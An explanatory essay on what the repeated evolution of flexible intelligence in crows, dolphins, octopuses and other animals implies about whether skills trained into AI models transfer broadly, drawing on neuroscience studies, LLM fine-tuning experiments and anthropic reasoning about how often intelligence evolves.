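# What the convergent evolution of animal intelligence implies about how general AI capabilities become

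## The question, the two arguments and the background they need

Convergent evolution is the independent origin of similar traits in separate lines of descent. Wings, which birds and bats evolved separately, are the standard example. Flexible problem-solving seems to be another. Apes, crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and octopuses all show some of it, although their common ancestors lacked most of it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that learning under varied demands tends to produce general ability, and they expect the skills that developers train into AI systems to carry over to many other tasks. Others point out that few animals have evolved this ability and that large brains use a lot of energy, and they expect AI systems to be strong on whatever their training covered and weaker elsewhere.

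*Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with eight wild-caught crows. Each bird faced a transparent box with food on a track inside, and each quickly learned to push the food out with a long stick. The experimenters then replaced the long sticks with hollow syringe barrels and some thinner rods that would fit into them, all too short to reach the food. Four of the crows pushed two pieces together and used the longer pole to get the food, after roughly four to six minutes of handling the parts. The other four kept poking with short pieces. When the experimenters swapped the syringe barrels for drinking straws, the four successful birds joined those as well, and one bird later built poles of three and four pieces when two would not reach.

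The other half of the pair is a language model, a program that learns to predict text. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained two copies of an openly available model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The other made its own attempts at the same problems and was rewarded when the final answer was right. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 49.8% for the imitating copy and 53.8% for the other. The researchers then tested both copies on tasks that involve little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The original model averaged 45.7% on these. The copy trained on its own attempts rose to 53.2%, while the imitating copy fell to 21.1%.

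The crow alone is very weak evidence about AI models. It matters as one of several animals that evolved flexible behaviour (behaviour that an individual changes to suit new circumstances, by learning or reasoning) from different starting points. If different routes keep producing general problem-solvers, the cause may be the problems rather than the routes, and an AI system that faces similarly varied problems might become one too. That is a large inference to draw from an experiment with crows and syringes, especially since it is unclear how the crows solved the puzzle. Von Bayern's team call the birds' mental processes "opaque" for now and think they probably include the species' inborn tendency to use tools, which would have prepared the crows for this kind of puzzle even though it was new to them.

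### Natural selection, convergence and homology

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and individuals with certain variants leave more offspring than others do, so that those variants become common over the generations. Any two lineages, or lines of descent, trace back to a last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives rough dates for the last common ancestors that humans share with other clever animals: about 100 million years ago for elephants, about 300 million for crows, and at least 560 million for octopuses. The ancestor shared with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system.

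Homology is similarity that two groups inherited from their common ancestor, while convergence is similarity that they evolved independently. Bird and bat wings are an example of both. They are homologous as forelimbs because both are modified versions of the same inherited limb. The bones in a bat's wing have the same arrangement as those in a human hand, as the National Center for Science Education points out in *What is Homology?*. But the last common ancestor of birds and bats could not fly, so as wings they are convergent.

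For this reason, Thanukos (2008), in *Bringing Homologies Into Focus*, argues that a statement about homology must specify which organisms and which aspect of a trait it concerns. In her main example, humans and squid evolved their complex, lens-based eyes separately, but both inherited a gene, Pax6, that helps control how eyes develop. Similarly, crows and apes may have evolved their problem-solving separately (discussed in the next section), but it relies on nerve cells that both inherited. A claim that intelligence is convergent must therefore specify which animals and which part of their intelligence it concerns.

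A trait can also be widespread without being convergent. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, give the example of hooves, which many animals have because they share an ancestor that had them. This shows that hooves do no great harm, but not that evolution repeatedly produces them. Even real convergence depends on where a lineage starts. Sharks and dolphins evolved much the same streamlined body because both chase fish through water, but both were already vertebrates, and invertebrates under similar conditions did not take that shape. Kulveit and Hadshar use "basin" for the range of starting conditions from which selection pulls lineages towards the same result.

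### How a language model acquires its skills

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its errors smaller. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, often worked answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The two copies in the mathematics experiment differed only in that one was fine-tuned on worked answers and the other was trained with reinforcement learning.

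Transfer occurs when learning one task improves performance on another. Near transfer reaches similar tasks and far transfer reaches dissimilar ones, with no agreed line between them. A crow that moves from syringes to straws shows near transfer. How far the benefit reaches seems to depend on the stage of training. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of teaching models mathematics. Continued pretraining on mathematical text helped general reasoning to some extent. Training on short worked solutions mostly did not, but the gains from long chains of reasoning and from reinforcement learning transferred much better.

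The size and even the direction of the effect also depend on the choice of outside test, so relying on a single test can mislead. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the imitating copy did badly on conversation and instructions, and its score on a programming test fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, but its score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 42.6% to 55.9%.

### The two arguments

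The argument for broad transfer runs as follows.

1. Flexible problem-solving arose independently several times.
2. What arose is general, and not a bundle of special skills.
3. It arose because varied and changing problems favour general solutions.
4. AI training presents varied problems in a relevantly similar way.
5. So trained capabilities should tend to transfer widely.

This argument combines pieces from several people. Kulveit and Hadshar supply the first premise and a version of the fourth. They list primates, crows, whales and dolphins, and elephants as separate origins of higher intelligence, and they argue that when very different species converge, the pressures responsible probably apply to AI systems too. They concede that biology and AI are very different, and that it can be hard to tell where a basin ends. The fourth premise is weak on this point, because someone has to show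 that AI training starts inside the basin.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy stated the third premise clearly in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, evolution can build in the right behaviour before birth if the world is predictable, but if the world changes too fast for that, selection favours animals that work things out during their own lives. Patel added a refinement from the writer Gwern, who thinks this happens only in a narrow range of conditions, where a problem matters enough to be worth learning but is not so constant that genes could hold the answer.

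Some direct evidence from AI models supports this conclusion. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer's command line responds to commands. The model's score on that task rose by 14.2 points. It also improved in three areas left out of this training, by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 in calls to external tools. The paper interprets these gains as a sign that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. However, all four areas involve text-based computer environments, so the transfer was between similar areas. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the training drew on knowledge the model already had from earlier stages.

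The argument against starts from the same animals.

1. Such ability arose in few lineages.
2. It needed particular pressures and a way to pay its costs.
3. Even there it stays partly tied to the animal's way of life.
4. AI training likewise rewards only what it contains.
5. So capability should thin out beyond the trained range.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues for the first two premises. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, and cyanobacteria for billions, without anything like general intelligence. Klotz argues that in stable conditions a large brain wastes energy that could have gone into growth or offspring. But Klotz is arguing against the belief that general intelligence helps a species survive, and concludes by urging caution in building machines that have it. All of this is compatible with intelligence being thoroughly general in the few places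 where it appears.

The third premise needs separate evidence, and *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) provides some. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and remember routes between distant plants. Compared with related butterflies, they have a larger brain region for learning and better long-term visual memory, but they are no better at learning smells. This shows that an improved memory can stay confined to one sense. It shows less about crows, because butterflies are not considered strong problem-solvers. A review, *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, is more directly relevant. It describes the evidence that New Caledonian crows excel at anything beyond their tool skills as still uncertain.

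In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems from the earlier experiment to train two models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, with reinforcement learning. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The researchers conclude that success in the training subject does not reliably predict what happens outside it. The training method also matters. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one protocol for mathematics training raised a model's score on a test of information search by 1.7 percentage points, while protocols that supplied fixed reference material lowered it. These results fit neither conclusion well. They count against wide transfer as a default. But if ability simply faded with distance from the training subject, it would fade in both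 models, and here the same training data helped one model on a task and hurt the other.

The premises conflict less than the conclusions do. "Several times" and "in few lineages" can both describe a handful of origins among very many lineages. An unpredictable environment is also one of the particular pressures the sceptical argument depends on. Karpathy holds both views. He is surprised that intelligence evolved at all, would expect it to be fairly rare, and thinks changing environments produce it. The serious disagreement is over whether the ability is general in the animals that have it, and over what AI training resembles. On the second point, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) partly supports both sides. It likens the repeated evolution of eyes to the way different AI systems seem to arrive at similar internal representations, but it also notes that people design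 those systems and choose their data, so the pressures on them differ from those in nature.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the older literature asks whether intelligence is easy to find, meaning whether a blind search such as evolution will find it without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom address this question because Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had argued since 1976 that if evolution could produce intelligence, engineers could too. They point out that any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rare that is in the universe, so the human case by itself proves little. Crows and octopuses are better evidence because their abilities evolved outside the human line, and humans could have existed to ask the question even if those abilities had not evolved.

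Whether intelligence is general once found is a separate question. General here means domain-general, with one mental mechanism serving many kinds of task. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a crow's brain might work in a way that is hard to build upon, like a chess program that beats any human at chess but cannot easily be adapted to anything else. According to Patel, Shulman and Gwern take the bolder view that birds do have an algorithm that would improve with a bigger brain, and lack only a way of life that would make the extra weight worthwhile. Biologists and AI researchers also look for generality by checking whether animals or AI systems that score well on one task score well on others, a tendency that the general factor summarises.

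Finally, there is the question whether a particular skill transfers, which one can settle only by teaching one thing and testing another.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Visual organs may have evolved hundreds of times, so they are evidently easy for evolution to find, but they are useful only for seeing. Human intelligence is about as general as anything known, yet it may have been very hard to find. A person with wide abilities who memorises the Finnish case endings gets no better at chess, so having general ability doesn't mean that learning one task improves every other. The command-line training helped with software engineering, perhaps because the two tasks share some parts, which is possible without any general faculty.

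This leaves a gap between the premises and the conclusion of the argument for broad transfer. Even if varied training produces a general system, one that can do or learn many things, teaching it one more thing may not improve the rest. A model could also look general because its training covered a great many tasks, each learned more or less separately. Good scores on a wide range of tests fit that explanation as well as they fit real transfer, so telling the two apart requires knowing what was in the training data.

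## How many times intelligence evolved, and what the count can show

The argument for broad transfer begins with the claim that flexible problem-solving evolved independently several times. Most of the disagreement is over how much two lineages can share and still count as separate cases. A generous standard gives five or six cases, while a strict one can reduce the count to one or two.

### The candidate lineages

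A lineage can inherit from a shared ancestor only what that ancestor already had, so the dates of the last common ancestors matter. Most of the dates below come from Shulman and Bostrom. The date for whales and dolphins comes from *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007), a reply to the claim that whale brains grew large mainly to cope with cold water.

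| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | One documented ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 million years ago | recognising themselves in a mirror |
| Whales and dolphins | over 95 million years ago | copying another's actions on request |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | recognising themselves in a mirror |
| Crows and parrots | about 300 million years ago | making a hook from wire (a crow), counting (a parrot) |
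| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | unscrewing jar lids |

The dolphin experiments are the most carefully controlled of these. Marino and colleagues describe an experiment in Honolulu where two bottlenose dolphins could see each other across a partition, but not each other's trainers. One dolphin performed an action on its trainer's signal, and the second dolphin's trainer then signalled it either to copy that action or to do a different one. Both dolphins copied familiar and new actions. They later copied people at the poolside or on a television screen, and one used its tail in place of a human leg.

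The crow in the table is Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook and lifted a bucket of food out of a vertical tube without training. She belonged to the same tool-using species as the crows that joined syringes, so an inborn tendency to use tools may have helped her too. The parrot is Alex, an African grey who could count and identify objects. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* mentions Alex and lists the octopus feats, which include escaping from aquarium tanks and carrying shells as shields. These feats are hard to compare with copying or counting. In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) review memory and planning in crows and in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). They think such abilities probably arose under convergent pressures, but leave open how they evolved.

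Not every row counts as a separate origin of intelligence. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was an ape, and presumably a clever one, so the two species probably owe much of their intelligence to a single origin. Whales are more likely to be a separate case. They descend from even-toed hoofed mammals and appeared about 55 million years ago, and the earliest whales did not have unusually large brains for their size. Brain size increased greatly later, in toothed whales, long after their lineage had split from that of primates. Their neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, also has an unusual structure and lacks one of the typical layers. Even so, these origins are not fully independent, because whales, elephants and apes all started from a mammalian brain, and crows and parrots both started from a bird brain.

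In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, recounted in *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted far more strictly. He went by phylum, the broadest division of the animal kingdom, and found intelligence in one of more than 28, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. He considered the cephalopods a doubtful second case. Every row of the table except the last falls within the vertebrates' phylum, so Mayr would count them all as one case. Whether that is fair depends on how much of their intelligence birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 address this question directly.

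### What birds and mammals evolved separately

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it includes the neocortex, which has six layers of neurons. In birds it consists mostly of unlayered clusters of neurons, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped the wiring of this ridge and found circuits that resembled those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. For decades afterward, the two sides continued to rely on these different kinds of evidence.

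Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues combined the two methods in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. Amniotes are mammals, birds and other reptiles, and the researchers date their last common ancestor to about 320 million years ago. In the circuit they studied, some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine the signals, and a third set sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers injected chick embryos at different stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later looked at where the marked neurons had ended up. They compared the results with the known order of development in mice and with new data from geckos.

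The neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. In the chick's ridge the receiving neurons form first, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse become combining neurons, but the last to form in the chick's ridge take no part in the circuit. The neurons also form in different places, as Puelles had found. Geckos have both arrangements, with an upper circuit that forms much as the mammalian one does and a lower circuit that forms like the bird's. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats, because the end products work alike but develop in the embryo by very different routes.

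Two other teams compared the cells themselves. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) recorded which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of other neurons, had clear counterparts in the mouse. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged a good deal since the common ancestor, except around the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where they had changed little.

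Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, studied enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help to switch those genes on in particular kinds of cell. They trained separate neural networks for humans, mice and chickens to predict a cell's type from these stretches, then gave chicken DNA to the mouse and human networks. The networks matched the supporting cells of the brain almost one to one and recognised the broad classes of neuron. In finer comparisons, the inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while the excitatory ones had diverged more. When the researchers put chicken enhancers into living mouse brains, the enhancers were active in the corresponding cell types. They conclude that some of the control programs probably go back to the common ancestor, and that birds and mammals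 later modified them or put them to new uses.

All three teams found that excitatory neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the bird pallium, resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. This resemblance does not fit a simple story of separate origins. Zaremba and colleagues called it a previously unknown homology in their 2024 preprint, but in the abstract of the published version they more cautiously described the patterns of gene activity as "akin".

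The case for separate origins rests partly on the assumption by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues that embryos must still build homologous circuits in the same way, so different construction implies different origins. Zaremba and colleagues found that in chickens, neurons from two different regions of the pallium become more alike in their gene activity late in development. This casts some doubt on the assumption, because it shows that a neuron's place of origin does not fully determine what it becomes. Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thinks the results are closer to Karten's view.

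It's easy to take more from these studies than they contain. The animals were chickens, mice, geckos and lizards, with some human data, and included no crow or parrot. What seems to have evolved twice is a type of circuit for processing sensory information, and a great many birds and mammals have it without being notable problem-solvers. The circuits are equipment that crows and apes later put to use. That crows and apes also became clever separately follows mainly from the family tree, since their common ancestor was a lizard-like animal and most of its descendants are nothing like as flexible. (Evidence that crow and monkey brains carry out similar computations is a separate matter.)

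### Why independence comes in degrees

Two origins of intelligence can be independent in some respects and not in others. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons and could probably learn a little, since even nematode worms, which also descend from it, can form simple associations. The common ancestor of birds and mammals also had a pallium and most of the types of inhibitory neuron. Crows and apes each extended an ability to learn that they had inherited, so comparing birds with mammals can't show how hard it was for neurons or learning to evolve in the first place.

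Shared genes link separate lineages more subtly. Human and squid eyes evolved separately, but both depend on the inherited gene Pax6. Shulman and Bostrom add that all eyes use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. They suggest that brains may similarly depend on some obscure mechanism that every clever lineage needed and that arose once by great luck.

The octopus genome hints at how this could look. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) describes two gene families that expanded enormously in octopuses. Biologists had previously seen such expansions only in vertebrates, and one of the families, the protocadherins, is important for neuron development. The expansions seem to have happened separately in the two groups, starting from the same inherited genes. Other features of the octopus nervous system have no parallel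 in vertebrates. Octopuses and their close relatives edit more than half of their RNA transcripts, the working copies of genes from which cells make proteins, while humans do this for only a handful of genes.

Lineweaver takes the point about shared history furthest. Animals that evolved eyes separately were one lineage for about 3,500 million years and have been apart for roughly 500 million, only about 12% of their history. Lineweaver compares their common genetic machinery to a set of toggle switches and argues that lineages with the same switches will often flip the same ones. The percentage is not very informative, because for most of the shared time there were no brains to improve. The switches are a better argument, especially for dolphins and humans, whose common ancestor already had a head, a small brain and genes with a long history of adjusting it.

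*Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (Raia and Melchionna, 2026) reports similar evidence from Sansalone and colleagues, who compared brain mass, body mass and neuron counts across 201 species of mammals, birds, turtles, lizards and snakes. They found that major shifts in how fast neuron numbers evolve were very rare and very old. The rate fell in turtles, lizards and snakes. One of the groups in which it rose contains primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals, and therefore also whales and dolphins. If that shift happened at the base of the group, primates and dolphins both inherited it, and their large brains are partly the result of one event. Elephants belong to another branch of mammals, so they would not have inherited that shift.

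But a faster rate is not the same as intelligence, since Raia and Melchionna's example among birds is the fowl, the group that includes chickens. The same editorial also describes a case among close relatives. DeMay-Pouliot and colleagues compared 51 primate species and found that Crus I, a part of the cerebellum connected to the front of the neocortex, roughly doubled in relative size in two groups of South American monkeys and expanded independently in the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia. A neighbouring part that mainly controls movement did not show this pattern. These expansions reasonably count as separate events, but each enlarged the same inherited structure, so we can learn little from them about what other designs might have worked.

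Lineages can share evolutionary pressures as well as genes. Intelligence may be useful partly because other clever animals are around as competitors, predators or prey. If cleverer mammals pushed birds to become cleverer, or the reverse, the two origins share a cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than two. This probably explains some of the overlap, but not all of it, because birds compete largely with other birds, and mammals have competed with many kinds of animal that didn't become much cleverer. Octopuses are the best candidates for a separate case because their lineage split from the vertebrates so early and because they live in the sea, though they too have interacted with fish and marine mammals.

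Intelligence in birds and mammals evolved only partly independently, so together they count as somewhere between one origin and two. Octopuses come closest to a full second case. No one has a principled way to calculate an exact count.

### Why the human case does not count

Only origins outside the human line are good evidence, since humans would find intelligence in their own past however rare it is. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities, both consistent with the existence of humans. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does.

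People could have existed without bat sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence of how often it evolves. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first. Octopus and crow intelligence are evidence in the same way, because people could have existed without them too.

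That reasoning depends on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist (or from some relevant class of them). Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, observers also count their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a fair coin. Ten people are created in numbered rooms if it lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone wakes up and learns that their room is one of the first ten. Under self-sampling alone, heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in such a room on heads and only 1% would be on tails. If the self-indication assumption is added, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number cancels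 that advantage, so the chances are even.

Under self-sampling, the existence of humans is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence has to come from the animal record. Self-indication almost settles the question in favour of easy evolution before anyone looks at an animal, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not extremely difficult. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from almost no facts. Even under self-indication, humans' late appearance in Earth's history and the absence of visible aliens count against intelligence being extremely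 easy to evolve. The number of times intelligence evolved therefore matters mostly under self-sampling.

It still leaves several explanations standing. In a set of slides, Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists three that fit the existence of clever octopuses, crows and elephants:

- human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system;
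- animal intelligence is easy to evolve, but the step from there to human intelligence is hard;
- the common ancestor happened to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The hard-step explanation remains plausible because no second species has reached the human level, and because a crow's brain may work in a way that does not scale up. However, the lack of a second species is weaker evidence than it seems, because humans now occupy the role of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction, including their closest relatives. If the first species to reach the human level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

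Comparisons among animals also cannot rule out the lucky ancestor, because every lineage in the table would have inherited what that ancestor gained by luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve without the animal record showing it. The record also cannot show how much luck was involved in Earth's geology and place in the solar system, although Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these pose problems for anyone designing AI.

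They use timing to narrow the remaining possibilities. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of the steps happen in time, the chance that they are all complete by a given fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f* multiplied by itself once for each step, or

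$$P = f^{\,n}$$

for *n* steps. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would be at least that early, which is plausible enough. With twenty, only about 1% would be. So there were probably not many hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them falls in the six million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. The model can't reveal how hard that one would have been. Among planets that succeed, a step that would normally take ten billion years and one that would normally take ten trillion look much the same.

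### Picking the lineages after the fact

Lineweaver objects to the way people draw up lists of clever animals. He criticises a well-known graph by Harry Jerison, who studied fossil brains, which shows brain size relative to body size rising in several groups over 200 million years. Lineweaver points out that Jerison chose this trait because humans have an extreme amount of it, and that the history of any extreme trait will look like a trend when traced backwards. A graph of nose length in elephants and their ancestors would show a similar rise, and a few other animals, such as tapirs and aardvarks, also have long noses, but people don't take this as evidence that evolution tends towards trunks.

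The graph also gives some single species their own line, while thousands of other species share one. When Lineweaver removes the lines for dolphins, for birds, and for hoofed mammals and carnivores, the only remaining increase is on the line leading to humans. The other groups stayed roughly level, and he thinks they represent the great majority of species. In the debate with Mayr, Sagan had argued that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Lineweaver sides with Mayr because bacteria and their relatives have spent about three billion years as a separate line without becoming smart. Brains can also shrink. Raia and Melchionna describe how relative neocortex size fell in the ancestors of marmosets and owl monkeys.

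Lineweaver's objection is strong against the idea of a general drive towards human-like intelligence, but weaker against the claim that flexible problem-solving arose more than once. Dolphins and birds are still separate cases even though someone went looking for them. However, a list of only the successes omits the number of lineages that had a similar chance to evolve flexible problem-solving and did not evolve it.

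An example with invented numbers shows how much each of these things matters. Suppose that ten groups of animals outside the human line had a real chance to evolve flexible problem-solving. If it is easy, each group had a 20% chance of doing so, and if it is hard, each had a 1% chance. Someone starts out sceptical and gives the easy hypothesis a probability of 10%. For *k* effectively independent origins among the ten groups, the evidence favours "easy" over "hard" by a factor of

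$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.99}\right)^{10-k}$$

where the left-hand part comes from the groups that succeeded and the right-hand part from those that did not.

| Effectively independent origins (invented example) | Factor in favour of "easy" | Probability of "easy", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.9 | 25% |
| Two | 73 | 89% |
| Three | 1,800 | 99.5% |

The conclusion changes when the count goes from one origin to two, but hardly changes when it goes from two to three. Someone who thinks shared genes and pressures link all the clever animals should count one origin, as in the first row, and remain doubtful. Counting octopuses separately gives two origins, the second row, and also separating birds from mammals gives three, the third row. So the technical dispute over bird and mammal brains matters less than it might seem to someone who already counts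 octopuses separately, but a great deal to someone who doesn't.

Lineweaver's objection affects the other part of the formula, the number of groups that had a real chance. If that number were thirty instead of ten, with still only two origins, the factor would fall from 73 to about 1. The two origins would then be no evidence either way, and the sceptic would stay at 10%. Nobody knows the right number. It depends on which animals faced conditions in which flexible behaviour would have been useful, and perhaps jellyfish shouldn't be counted because they had no use for it.

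The difference also separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that intelligence is feasible, meaning that evolution can find it on one planet without absurd luck. A handful of origins supports this even if most lineages never come close. The argument for broad transfer needs the stronger claim that varied demands *tend* to produce general ability. That depends on how many lineages faced such demands and stayed inflexible, which a list of clever animals doesn't show. In this example, "easy" only means easy for animals that already have neurons, so even the bottom row of the table is compatible with a very lucky ancestor.

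### A higher count makes for a weaker trait

The calculation in the example would work equally well for eyes, because it doesn't require the trait to be general. The count also depends on the definition. Lineweaver follows Sagan in defining human-like intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, and by that definition it has evolved once. Octopuses have been evolving separately from us for some 600 million years and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million, but neither has built a radio telescope, though living underwater without hands would have hindered the dolphins. A looser definition, such as solving some new problems by learning, includes crows, parrots, elephants, octopuses and probably many more. Loosening the definition raises the count, but it also includes animals whose abilities might be a set of separate skills. The count is therefore highest for the kind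 of intelligence that provides the least evidence of generality. To support the premise that what evolved is general, researchers have to test the same animals on many different tasks.

People first made these counts to judge whether general AI was feasible, a question that has since lost much of its importance. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems by brute force on a computer would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second for a year. The fastest computer at the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Even a century of steady hardware improvement would not have closed that gap, so they fell back on a more general argument, like Moravec's, that engineers can match evolution. Engineers then took a different route and trained large neural networks on human text and on tasks with checkable answers. By late 2026 the resulting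 systems do expert work in mathematics, software and other fields. Shulman and Bostrom had also allowed that real neurons might involve some extraordinary difficulty that simple models of them miss, but any such difficulty has not kept networks of much simpler artificial units from doing this work.

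## Whether brains and neural networks arrive at the same computations

Two systems can be alike in their behaviour, in their circuits (the cells or units and the connections between them), or in their computations (the steps that turn an input into an output). Any one of these similarities can occur without the others. For example, an animal could pick the larger of two groups of dots using neurons that each respond most to a preferred number, such as three or five, or using neurons whose activity rises with the number of dots. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review, describes an artificial network that developed units of the rising kind after learning to reconstruct 51,200 pictures of up to 32 objects. Crows and monkeys have neurons with preferred numbers, although some animals have the rising kind too. Similar circuits don't guarantee similar behaviour either, since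 chickens have sensory circuits like those of mammals but behave differently.

The argument for broad transfer depends mainly on whether very different brains keep arriving at the same computations. If they do, those computations may be especially good or hard to avoid, and artificial networks might arrive at them too. But crows and apes might behave alike while each relies on its own collection of tricks, in which case AI training would have no common solution to find.

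### Working memory in crows and monkeys

The best biological case concerns working memory, which holds information for a few seconds for an animal to use. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, gave two carrion crows a task adapted from an experiment with rhesus monkeys and estimated that the birds could hold about four items, similar to the monkeys. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, then recorded from 362 neurons while two crows did the task. The neurons were in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a part of the bird pallium that performs many of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, the front region of the neocortex involved in planning and control.

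In one experiment, crows saw two to five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds. The screen went blank for a second, then the squares came back and the crows had to peck the one that had changed colour. They were right 96% of the time when there was one square on the side where the change occurred, 78% when there were two and 58% when there were three. Extra squares on the other side made little difference, so each half of the visual field seems to have its own limit. Monkeys show the same pattern.

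The neurons carried roughly half as much information about a square's colour when a second square appeared on the same side. Hahn and colleagues explain this by divisive normalization, in which the activity of a whole pool of neurons scales down the response of each one. Suppose a neuron fires at rate $r_1$ when one colour appears alone and at rate $r_2$ when another does. If both colours have equal influence, the rate for the two together, $r_{12}$, should be about the average, so

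$$r_{12}-r_1 = 0.5\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for red and 10 for green, so it distinguishes them well. Adding a second square that would produce a rate of 12 on its own pulls both rates halfway towards 12, to 16 and 11, and makes the two colours harder to tell apart. The researchers used scaled versions of the differences in the equation and measured a slope of 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay, very close to the predicted 0.5. Some other neurons distinguished colours only when there were more squares. Normalization that favours the attended square could explain these too, but the experiment did not control the birds' attention.

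This is good evidence that two different circuits perform the same computation, because the crow's NCL lacks the layers of the monkey's prefrontal cortex. It is weaker evidence that crows and monkeys converged on something special to intelligence, because normalization also occurs in fruit flies and in brain areas that only process sensory input. Crows and monkeys may both use a very old and common operation for memory. The match also depends on giving both animals the same task. In a slightly different memory task, monkey prefrontal neurons encoded location and carried almost no information about colour.

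Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, place working memory in a longer list. They propose four features that brains may need for complex cognition and that birds and mammals evolved separately:

- a large number of neurons in the parts of the pallium that lie between sensing and movement;
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply to these areas of dopamine, a chemical that signals whether actions have succeeded;
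- working-memory activity that comes in short bursts and changes over time.

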